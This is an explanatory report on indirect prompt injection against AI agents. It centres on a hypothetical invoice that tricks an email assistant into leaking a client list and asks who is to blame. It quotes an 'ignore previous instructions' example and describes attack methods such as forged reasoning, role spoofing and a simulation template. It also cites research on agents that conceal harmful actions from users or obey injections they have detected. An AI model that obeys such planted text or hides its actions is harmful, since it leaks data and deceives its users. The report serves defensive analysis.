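# Who is at fault when an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in what it reads: the model, the deployer or the user?

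## What happens when an AI agent obeys a line in a document, and who has a hand in it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives, one small piece at a time. By itself a model can only produce text, but an agent built on the same model can change a file, fill in a web form or answer an email, and can do several of these in a row with nobody typing in between. The term is still loosely defined. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues goals for a user with the help of external tools.

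A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email, running a command or reading a file. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes tool use as a loop. The model produces a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, the application's code runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model as text. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, so one company can both supply the model and run the tool. In either case, the model's output affects the world only through ordinary software that somebody wrote.

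An agent's permissions are what its credentials allow it to do, regardless of its written instructions. If a firm tells its agent never to email client files to outsiders, but the agent's account can open those files and email any address, the agent still has permission to send them.

Prompt injection is an attack that puts crafted text into a model's prompt, the text it receives, to make it act against the wishes of those entitled to instruct it. The attacker can type the text into the system (direct injection) or place it in an email, web page or file that the agent reads during a task (indirect injection). David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its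 previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

That hidden text is an embedded instruction, a command that someone with no authority over the agent has placed in material the agent reads. The lack of authority makes it an attack. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who plant such commands in their own product descriptions, and noted that the right to publish a description doesn't give them the right to direct a shopper's agent. The sellers in their tests gained no new permissions and never saw the shopper's private information, but they didn't need to because the agent already had access to it. An embedded instruction can also sit in plain view, in quoted correspondence or in the body of a web page, as a June 2026 guide for lawyers on the legal research site LLRX notes.

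### The invoice

Suppose a small firm uses an email assistant. A software company built the assistant around a language model that a different company trained. The firm's owner connected it to the office mailbox and the shared drive, so it can read the inbox, open client files and send mail to any address. The office manager asks it to go through the overnight messages and deal with anything from suppliers. One message looks like a supplier's invoice. Under the amount due, a line asks the assistant to forward the current client list to an address given below, "so that we can update our records". The assistant sends the list to a stranger without asking anyone to confirm.

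Five parties had a hand in this:

- The model developer is the company that trained the language model.
- The application developer is the company that built the assistant and decided how it calls tools and when it asks for confirmation.
- The deployer is the firm, which put the assistant to work and gave it credentials and data.
- The user is the office manager, who set the task. In a one-person business the user and the deployer would be the same person.
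- The attacker is whoever wrote the line in the invoice.

Anthropic illustrates the risk with a hypothetical vendor inquiry that contains instructions, in white-on-white text, to forward every email containing the word "confidential". A similar attack worked when OpenAI tested its own agent in December 2025, Gizmodo reported. A planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent came across the email while drafting an out-of-office reply, and sent the letter.

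### Step by step

The manager's request comes first, and its wording matters a little. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) advises users against very broad instructions, such as "take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for a stranger's text to steer the agent. The manager could have asked for a list of the overnight invoices with the amounts due, which would have made the forwarding request stand out as unrelated to the task. OpenAI concedes, though, that narrow instructions do not guarantee safety, and most people would readily give a human assistant the same request the manager gave the agent.

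Next the application fetches the messages and puts their text into the prompt, alongside the manager's request and the product's standing instructions. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, and current models enforce no firm boundary within it, for reasons covered in the next section. The application developer makes most of the decisions at this step. It could have marked the invoice as outside material or scanned it for commands, although David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a command endlessly. He prefers a rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open the client files, because the stranger can't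 open them. The deployer could have applied a cruder restriction by letting the assistant process mail only from known senders. With either restriction, a firm that deals with new suppliers every week would lose part of what it bought the assistant for.

In the bad case, the model then outputs a structured request to open the client list. It could instead have told the manager that the invoice contained an odd instruction. Which it does depends heavily on training, which is the model developer's responsibility. Anthropic says it shows its models injections inside simulated web pages and rewards them for recognising the commands and refusing to comply. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that flag suspicious text before the model acts on it. But when it released Claude Opus 4.5, the company wrote that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection," and in June 2026 the Frontier Model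 Forum still described research into resisting injection as immature. The model developer could therefore have made the leak less likely, but could not have guaranteed that it would never happen.

The model then makes two tool calls. The first is a request to open the file, which the application runs, returning the client list to the model. The second is a request to send an email with the list attached. The application's code can stop either one. Before sending the email, it could compare the recipient with the firm's address book or wait for the manager's approval. The address book check works however persuasive the invoice is, because it doesn't involve a language model. Approval is less dependable. OpenAI asks users to look carefully at what an agent is about to send, but the Frontier Model Forum worries that people click through such requests, leaving only an illusion of oversight.

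Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, focuses mainly on the step where the software around the model acts on the model's output. His argument rests on Promise Theory, which describes systems made of independent parts, none of which can make promises on behalf of another. He argues from this that whoever receives an output is responsible for what they do with it. The software need not act on the model's output, "no matter how inappropriate" that output is, so responsibility for acting lies with the software and ultimately with its owner.

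This is partly right, since the model in the invoice case had no way to send anything. But the principle spreads responsibility widely. The mail tool received the application's request and could have refused it, so by the same reasoning the tool's configuration is responsible for letting the message through, and Burgess himself gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain. The principle is good for finding every point where somebody's system could have refused, but it gives little help in deciding which of those refusals anyone could reasonably have expected.

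Finally, the assistant sends the email, and the mail server accepts it because the credentials are valid. The deployer could have prevented the leak by restricting outgoing mail to approved addresses, or by keeping the client list somewhere the assistant could not open. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about a nearly identical email attack, which works only because the agent can read untrusted messages, reach sensitive data and send mail outside. If the deployer removes any one of these abilities, the client list stays safe even if the model obeys the line in the invoice. The deployer also decides what happens afterwards. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, partly because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can reveal them.

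### Who answers besides the attacker

The attacker is the wrongdoer because they wrote the line, meant it to work and got the list. Nothing the other four did or failed to do changes that. People dispute who else has to answer for it, largely because the attacker is so often out of reach. The firm may have only a throwaway email address to go on, while its clients want somebody to explain what happened and put it right. As the LLRX guide remarks about law firms, it makes no difference to a client whether the information leaked through a poisoned invoice or a lawyer's careless email.

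*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) raises the same question about a laboratory study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts and broad control over their own machines. One agent reset its owner's email setup because someone other than the owner had asked it to protect a secret. The request came in conversation rather than in a document, but the person making it similarly lacked authority. The paper lists as candidates for blame the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted control, and the company that trained the model. It does not choose among them, and says the answer depends on whether one is asking how people assign blame, how they ought to, or how courts settle the matter.

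Computing had this difficulty long before agents, and philosophers call it the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the standard case, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, inflated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these might have been harmless without the others. The invoice case is similar, since a more resistant model, a check on recipients or narrower permissions would each have kept the list inside the firm. Asking who could have stopped the leak therefore doesn't, by itself, pick out one party, though one or more of them may still be responsible.

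### Four things "at fault" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about the word "fault", which has four meanings that need to be kept separate. For example, someone who says the model was at fault may mean that it didn't work as it should, while someone who says the firm was at fault may mean that the firm should pay, and both can be right.

In the weakest sense, being at fault can mean having contributed causally, so that the harm would not have happened without this party's act or omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. In the invoice case, the office manager contributed causally because the manager's request led the assistant to open the message.

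Being at fault can also mean being defective, a sense that applies to products rather than people. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than a reasonable design would make it. The email assistant may be defective because it sends client files to an unknown address without any check, even if no one can identify a careless employee at the company that built it.

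It can also mean to deserve blame, which takes more than causing the harm. An older entry in the same encyclopedia, also called *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three conditions. The act must have caused the harm. It must have been faulty, meaning that it made harm inappropriately likely, on purpose or through negligence. And the harm must be of the sort that the act made likely, so the firm's owner isn't to blame for this leak merely because they were careless about, say, backups. Knowledge matters as well, since people generally excuse someone who could not have known what an act would lead to. If the owner had read warnings about prompt injection and still gave the assistant access to every client file, the owner deserves some blame. The manager, who made a routine request and had no say over access, probably deserves none. The philosopher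 Helen Nissenbaum noticed this pattern in computing in the 1990s, when she observed that the user's action typically sets off the harm but the faulty act was typically committed earlier by someone else, such as a designer.

Finally, it can mean owing compensation, which often follows from blame but does not have to. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that institutions sometimes make a party liable because it can afford to pay or holds a certain position, although it was not directly responsible for the harm. The firm may owe its clients compensation because it promised in its contracts to keep their details confidential, even if it took every precaution that could be expected of a small business. Nissenbaum urged people to keep accountability separate from liability to pay compensation, because compensation helps the victim, while accountability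 means examining what everyone involved did, which leads to better systems. If the firm pays its clients and the inquiry stops there, the software company may never have to explain why its product had no check on who receives a client list.

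## Why does a model obey text from someone with no right to instruct it?

The office manager sees a conversation with separate turns, but the model receives all of it, including the invoice and its own earlier output, as one long string. Software splits the string into tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. People can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because they arrive by different routes. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that everything reaches a model by the same route, so anything that distinguishes the manager's text from the supplier's has to be in the string itself.

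Role tags are meant to show the model where each segment of text came from. The software puts one of five tags at the start of each segment: system (standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies), reasoning (the private working that many models write before answering) or tool (whatever a tool returned). The invoice should arrive under a tool tag. An outsider can't forge a tag by typing it, because modern systems reserve special tokens for tags and treat the same characters as ordinary text when they appear inside a message.

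The true source of every segment is therefore available to the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find it by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the role next to it. A two-layer network, tiny by current standards, could do this, yet the researchers fooled every model they tested.

### Learning to obey, then learning whom

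A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a sum with another sum, as if it were writing a worksheet. Developers make it useful by training it to carry out requests. Edelman and colleagues note that this training at first taught models to follow instructions but not to choose between them, so a command in a web page worked much like one from the user.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed a remedy in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. In their scheme, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received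 the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text.

The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more resistant to attacks, including injections through kinds of tools not covered in training, though the researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed. They decided against training the model to ignore all lower-ranked instructions, because user requests also rank below the system message and ignoring them would make the model much less useful. But their first version treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as illegitimate.

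*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, adds a rank for the application developer between system and user, and gives an exact version of the rule. The rule starts with all possible responses and, going down the ranks, keeps only those that also satisfy each rank's instructions. If a rank's instructions would leave no responses, the rule skips that rank.

In the invoice example, the rule may not stop the model from forwarding the list. The manager asked the assistant to deal with anything from suppliers. If no standing instruction prohibited sending out client data, forwarding the list would not conflict with any higher-ranked instruction, and a model applying the rule literally could do it. Ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but few instructions in a stranger's text will conflict with a broad request.

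Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that kept revising its attempts. When people adapted their attacks to the trained model, it followed the higher-ranked instructions 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. To keep the model from learning to refuse whenever a password came up, they included harmless requests made to look forbidden and counted refusing them as failure.

### What the role probes found

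We can't tell from a model's behaviour alone why it obeyed the wrong text. It might have misidentified the source, or identified it correctly but failed to apply the ranking. Ye and colleagues built role probes to distinguish these two cases. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes internally for each token.

The researchers trained the probes on neutral passages from the web, wrapping each passage in all five role tags in turn. Because the words were identical in every version, a probe could learn only the internal effect of the tag. In real conversations, user text carries a user tag and also sounds like a user, so a probe could have learned either. Once trained, a probe gives each token in any text a probability for each role.

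They first tried it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as "own reasoning", while the user's words scored 3% and the model's replies 5%. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. They then wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, which should have made all of it user text, but the reasoning still scored 85% as the model's own and 2% as the user's.

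The passage's style evidently had the same effect inside the model as a reasoning tag, and it outweighed the real tag. Ye and colleagues compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from their clothes and way of talking instead of checking their ID. Guessing this way works unless the stranger is deliberately disguised.

One gardening conversation is weak evidence, and gpt-oss-20b has unusually well-separated roles, so the researchers repeated the test with 200 real conversations on four open models. This time they put the users' words under tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would also appear. The words still scored 76% to 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output.

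The researchers then tested whether this confusion leads to obedience. A model's own reasoning gets the most trust, since reasoning would be pointless if the model had to reconsider every conclusion. The researchers had another model write passages that justified a harmful request in the style of the target's reasoning, and put them in the user's message. Six OpenAI models that had almost always refused such requests now complied about 60% of the time, with one attempt per request and no revision. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the model's characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is strong evidence that the models complied because of the style.

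In a separate experiment, closer to the invoice example, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload the file. The researchers kept the command fixed and wrote 212 framings for it, some of which stated that it came from the user. They ran 1,000 single attempts and sorted them by how strongly the probe scored the command as user text. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by score.

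A framing might also help an attack in other ways, such as by making the command stand out on the page. But the probe score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role the framing claimed, so the claimed role doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Knowing the source and knowing the attack

A model can resist a hidden command in two ways, which Ye and colleagues call role perception and attack memorisation. With role perception, the model identifies the command as coming from a tool and therefore having no authority, regardless of its content. With attack memorisation, it refuses because the command resembles many in its training data, such as requests to upload files of passwords.

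A model that relies on the tag marking a text's source and one that relies on recognising familiar attacks will both refuse in a test that uses familiar attacks. They should behave differently when an attacker tries something new, because attackers can change the wording but not the tag. Rewording would not affect the model that relies on the tag, but the other is safe only against attacks similar to its training examples. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences are mostly memorisation, and point to models that score almost perfectly on standard tests but fail against people who keep adapting their attacks.

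Memorisation also causes problems for legitimate users. A model trained to treat requests to upload files as suspect will sometimes treat its owner's requests that way too. Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning, but seemed to do so by becoming suspicious of reasoning that didn't sound like their own, even when it was genuine.

The division is probably too neat. Both OpenAI groups found improvements against kinds of attack that their training had excluded, so models learn something broader than a list of known tricks. It is uncertain how much broader, and an experiment by Edelman and colleagues suggests that the difference can be very small. They trained one copy of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to resist text that sounds like another role, and a second copy to resist imitation tags. Each did very well on new examples of the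 kind it had trained on. But the copy trained against imitation tags got no better at resisting text that sounds like another role. The other copy improved only slightly on a few imitation tags and not at all on those in Qwen's own format.

### Is it really confusion about the source?

Research later in 2026 supports part of this account but also suggests that style is not the only misleading cue. Edelman and colleagues asked models directly whether a given snippet had come from a tool, and found that each model relied on a different mixture of content and apparent structure. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by misleading content but fell for imitation tags, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content.

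The order of instructions also matters. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of conflicting instructions. When both were in the same message, each model followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, this preference shrank or reversed. Fewer than 3% of replies mentioned any conflict, so someone in the manager's position would seldom get a warning.

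A more serious challenge is evidence that models register an injection and obey it anyway. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes worked well on eight open models, including on unfamiliar attacks. They then examined 634 turns from Qwen3-8B, a small model, in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection. Gupta and Tembey (2026) report in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that in 47.0% of these turns the model's written reasoning explicitly recognised the risk, but the model took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning didn't discuss the risk.

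Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. When the probe fired, they started the model's reasoning with a short reminder about injections, and successful attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% of trials to 2.9%. If the model had simply been mistaken about who was speaking, a reminder shouldn't have helped so much.

The two accounts can both be true. A probe for injections can respond to suspicious wording even if the model has misidentified the source, and a model can carry partial information about the source without using it. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports something like the second case. The researchers gave small open models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, and a probe could tell the two apart from the model's activations. In one Qwen model, altering that signal in the earlier layers tested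 never changed which tool the model chose, while altering it in later layers changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. None of the prompts included text imitating the user, so the experiment shows that models can represent the distinction, but not that they still do when an attacker imitates the user.

Gupta and Tembey compared several internal signals on two open models and found that role confusion tracked successful attacks. A stronger indicator was how far the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, had moved away from the user's task. However, they had adapted the role probe to measure resemblance to system text instead of user text, so the comparison wasn't quite a fair test of the probe. Role confusion is best seen as a well-supported part of the explanation. In at least some models, a separate failure to act on available information also contributes.

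### Two readings of the failure

Edelman and colleagues measured how often models carried out a set of malicious office tasks when the user requested them and when a tool result impersonated the user. Claude Opus 5 did so 28.6% of the time for the user and 29.7% of the time for the impostor. The test let attackers insert any characters they liked, including characters that some real tools would filter out. Even so, the near-identical figures suggest that the model treated the impostor's requests as it treated the user's, following instructions as it had been trained to. Neither this result nor the evidence above suggests that a model obeys because it favours the attacker.

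Developers trained these models both to follow instructions and to rank them by source. A model that obeys a command in a tool result over a conflicting, higher-ranked instruction has failed at the second task. The argument that the model did what it was built to do, and that the firm should have planned for it, is therefore only partly right. It is stronger where no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with the command, as may be true of the invoice. In that case, the manager's wording and the lack of a rule about client data share the causal responsibility.

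The opposite view is that a product is defective if it cannot tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. This view has some support, because the model's input contains the information needed to tell them apart, and the software running the model always has a record of each segment's true role. Edelman and colleagues used this record to build a detector that compares the true role with the one the model's activations indicate. It separated impersonation attacks from harmless text almost perfectly and required little extra computation. The detector needs access to the activations, so only the company running a closed model could install it. A developer that knew of such a check and left it out without good reason would be easier to blame.

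The role-confusion paper's experiments show that current models make this separation unreliably, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether better design or training could make them reliable. Willison (2026) goes too far in taking the paper as confirmation that models cannot make the separation. The detector also catches only text that a model mistakes for another role. The line in the invoice reads like a request from a supplier, so a model could identify its source correctly and still send the list, because handling suppliers' requests was the job. This report later discusses whether a known weakness that no developer has eliminated counts as a defect in law.

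Both readings also depend on the invoice having carried the right tag, which the application developer controls. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes correct labelling as a security requirement, because training gives more influence to any text under a privileged tag. Wallace and colleagues had already warned against products that put a task and a stranger's text in the same message, and advised sending them separately. If the email assistant put the invoice inside the manager's message, no tag marked the text as the supplier's. The defect would then be in the assistant's code, and even a model with perfect role perception might have sent the list.

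## What should a model do with embedded instructions, and how often does it fail?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published what their models should do with a line like the one in the invoice. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should treat instructions in quoted text, attachments or anything a tool returns as information, unless someone entitled to instruct it has given that text some authority. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 discusses almost the same case as the invoice. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding what to do based on the wishes of the people it works for.

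This goes further than the ranking rule in the last section, because an embedded instruction isn't acceptable just because it doesn't conflict with the manager's request. The line shows that somebody claiming to be a supplier wants the client list, and the assistant has to judge whether the manager would want to send it. "Deal with anything from suppliers" doesn't plausibly cover sending it. The standards leave room for judgement, since handling a genuine invoice also means acting on what a supplier wrote, such as the amount and the due date.

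Under the developer's own published standard, the model fails if it sends the list. Without that standard, the developer could answer any complaint by saying that the model follows instructions and had received one. The failure doesn't prove that the developer was careless, because the documents describe an aim. How much blame is due for missing that aim depends partly on how often models miss it and how hard anyone has tried to do better.

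### The Gray Swan competition

Much of the public evidence comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, with help from AI developers and government institutes. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

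Each scenario gave the participant one place to write, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a planted marketing email contains instructions to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to take the harmful action and give the user no hint of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model then judged the reply.

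The headline rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only cases where the model also concealed what it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. The most resistant models took it in 1% to 3% of attempts, and Opus 4.5 concealed only 24% of its harmful actions. A leak can harm the firm in the invoice example even if the assistant reports it, so the 0.5% headline rate for Opus 4.5 understates the firm's risk.

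Other features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. Someone sending a fake invoice to a small firm would have to guess most of this. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off filters around their models, and disabled extended reasoning for most models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems right for attacks that have to stay hidden, but they did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the agent, and they ran each attack only once.

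The differences between models matter more for blame than the absolute rates. General ability explained little of these differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A model's family and how its developer trained it seemed to matter more. If so, resistance depends at least partly on whether the developer chooses to work on it, and a developer whose model does far worse than its contemporaries should explain why.

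Yet some weaknesses were common to many developers' models. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks in the final collection that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate of any kind of attack, which fits the role-confusion experiments described earlier.

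### The rates in 2026

All of those models are now old, but newer figures appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report test results for a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses a later Gray Swan test with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among models from other companies, Muse Spark did best, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15.

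In September, Gray Swan tested Opus 5 again on a larger set of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Opus 5's failure rates rose to 0.4% on one attempt and 4.8% within 15. Fable 5.1's rates were 0.1% and 1.0%. The best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

A figure such as 0.2% therefore describes a model on a particular set of attacks, and it can double when the set changes. The comparison with rivals is also imperfect, because although Gray Swan ran the tests, Anthropic proposed the original competition and decides what goes into its system cards. Rival models ran on their public services, which may have had extra protection. Still, the gap is so large that these details probably don't explain all of it.

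Progress has not been steady. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less resistant to injection than Opus 4.7, although its safeguards closed the gap in practice. A firm therefore can't assume that its assistant has become safer when its software provider switches to a newer model. Models sold under one name can also differ. Terra and Luna, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, failed within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. Cheaper models are improving, though. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the October release of Claude Haiku 5.5, designed for quick and repetitive work.

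Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as more resistant to injection than Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports similar or better results on every injection test. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. These are probably instructions in text that users paste into their own messages, because Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists following such instructions as a possible problem and recommends marking pasted text.

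If that reading is right, the weakness arises in the case at the end of the last section, where the invoice is inside the manager's message and no tag marks it as the supplier's. An application developer who had the guide and still left pasted text unmarked would share the blame for what followed.

### The same model in different settings

How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's task and the software around the model. In the September test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools directly. The email assistant in the invoice case calls tools directly, so a firm using Fable 5.1 would have had fairly good reason to trust it with ordinary mail.

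Anthropic also ran tests with and without two extra layers of protection. The first is a set of probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected command. The second is a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run, which some products add through a setting called auto mode. In the July results for Opus 5 below, the coding and computer-use tests added only the probes, while the browser test used auto mode.

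| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success rate without safeguards | Success rate with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

None of the 1,290 browser attack attempts succeeded, but The Decoder's hopeful title, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, reads too much into that result. Even if the attempts were a fair sample of what attackers will do, a true success rate of about 0.2% could easily produce the same result. They are also unlikely to be a fair sample because, according to Anthropic's September card, the attacks came from tests on the older Opus 4.7, so their writers weren't trying to get past the protections now in place.

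The safeguards made a much larger difference for weaker models. Browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without protection and 0.08% with auto mode. Anthropic points out that its Cowork product never runs without any safeguards, so its customers would not face the higher rate there. But a software company that builds its own assistant on the same model needs to find out which safeguards it is getting. If it leaves out available protection that would have stopped a successful attack, the model still failed, but the company's decision allowed the attack to succeed.

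Safeguards can also interfere with each other. In the September coding test, Anthropic found that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, far more often than in the general test. A separate classifier, meant to stop people from using the model for hacking, repeatedly flagged the test tasks as suspicious and passed them to the older Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The probes reduced the overall rate to 2.05%.

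In that situation, someone who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would mostly have been relying on a different model. The resulting failures would be hard to blame on Fable 5.1, because they would come from how its developer had put the service together, which neither the deployer nor the user could change. The comparison is slightly unfair to Opus 4.8, however, because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker on earlier Claude models.

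### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever happened in the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For Opus 5 in the July test, *p* was 0.2% and *n* was 15, so the formula gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The reported figure was 2.0%. Rounding explains only some of the difference, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, gives 2.2%.

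The gap is much wider for models that fail more often. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time on one attempt, so the formula predicts 38% within 15 attempts, but the reported figure was 20.0%. In an older Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100, while the formula predicts over 99%.

The most likely explanation is that the chance of success varies widely between situations. For example, if 29 out of every 30 situations were completely safe and each attempt in the remaining one had a 6% chance of working, the average single-attempt rate would be 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, the attacker would succeed about 60% of the time in the weak situation and never in the others, for an average of 2.0%. These averages match the two figures reported for Opus 5. Many other mixtures would fit equally well, but any such variation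 makes the combined rate lower than the formula predicts, because further attempts achieve nothing in situations where the model is safe.

In the computer-use test, for example, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded without safeguards, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Roughly one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario, while none of the 2,600 attempts in the other scenarios did.

The average of 2.0% is lower than the formula predicts, but a particular deployer's risk may be higher. If its combination of instructions, tools and typical documents is weak, a persistent attacker will probably get through. The published figure doesn't show which combinations are weak, so the deployer or its software supplier would have to test the assistant as they actually use it.

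An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic notes, rather than keep trying one firm. If each assistant has a 0.1% chance of obeying the email, one will obey on average. That average is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but if the assistants share a model and a set-up, it is more likely that nearly all the emails fail or that many succeed together.

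### What a low rate does to blame

As models improve, failures become rarer, and this changes how much blame falls on the model and on its owner. A failure looks more like a malfunction in a model that resists nearly every known attack than in one that obeys one attempt in six. It is also easier to sympathise with the owner who trusted the more resistant model. An owner who gave the client list to Gemini 2.5 Pro with no other protection would have been relying on an assistant that skilled attackers could manipulate quite easily. It is much more reasonable to trust a model that resisted every tool-use attack in a large test.

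But even a small risk can be foreseeable. Anyone who reads the figures can expect the model to sometimes obey a stranger's instructions, even if they can't predict which message will cause it. The tests also keep getting harder. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained partly because its latest models had already mastered the common tests. Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark for a similar reason, and Gray Swan has built a stronger version of its coding attacker, which again succeeds at a high rate. A low attack success rate is therefore better evidence about attacks like those tested than about future ones.

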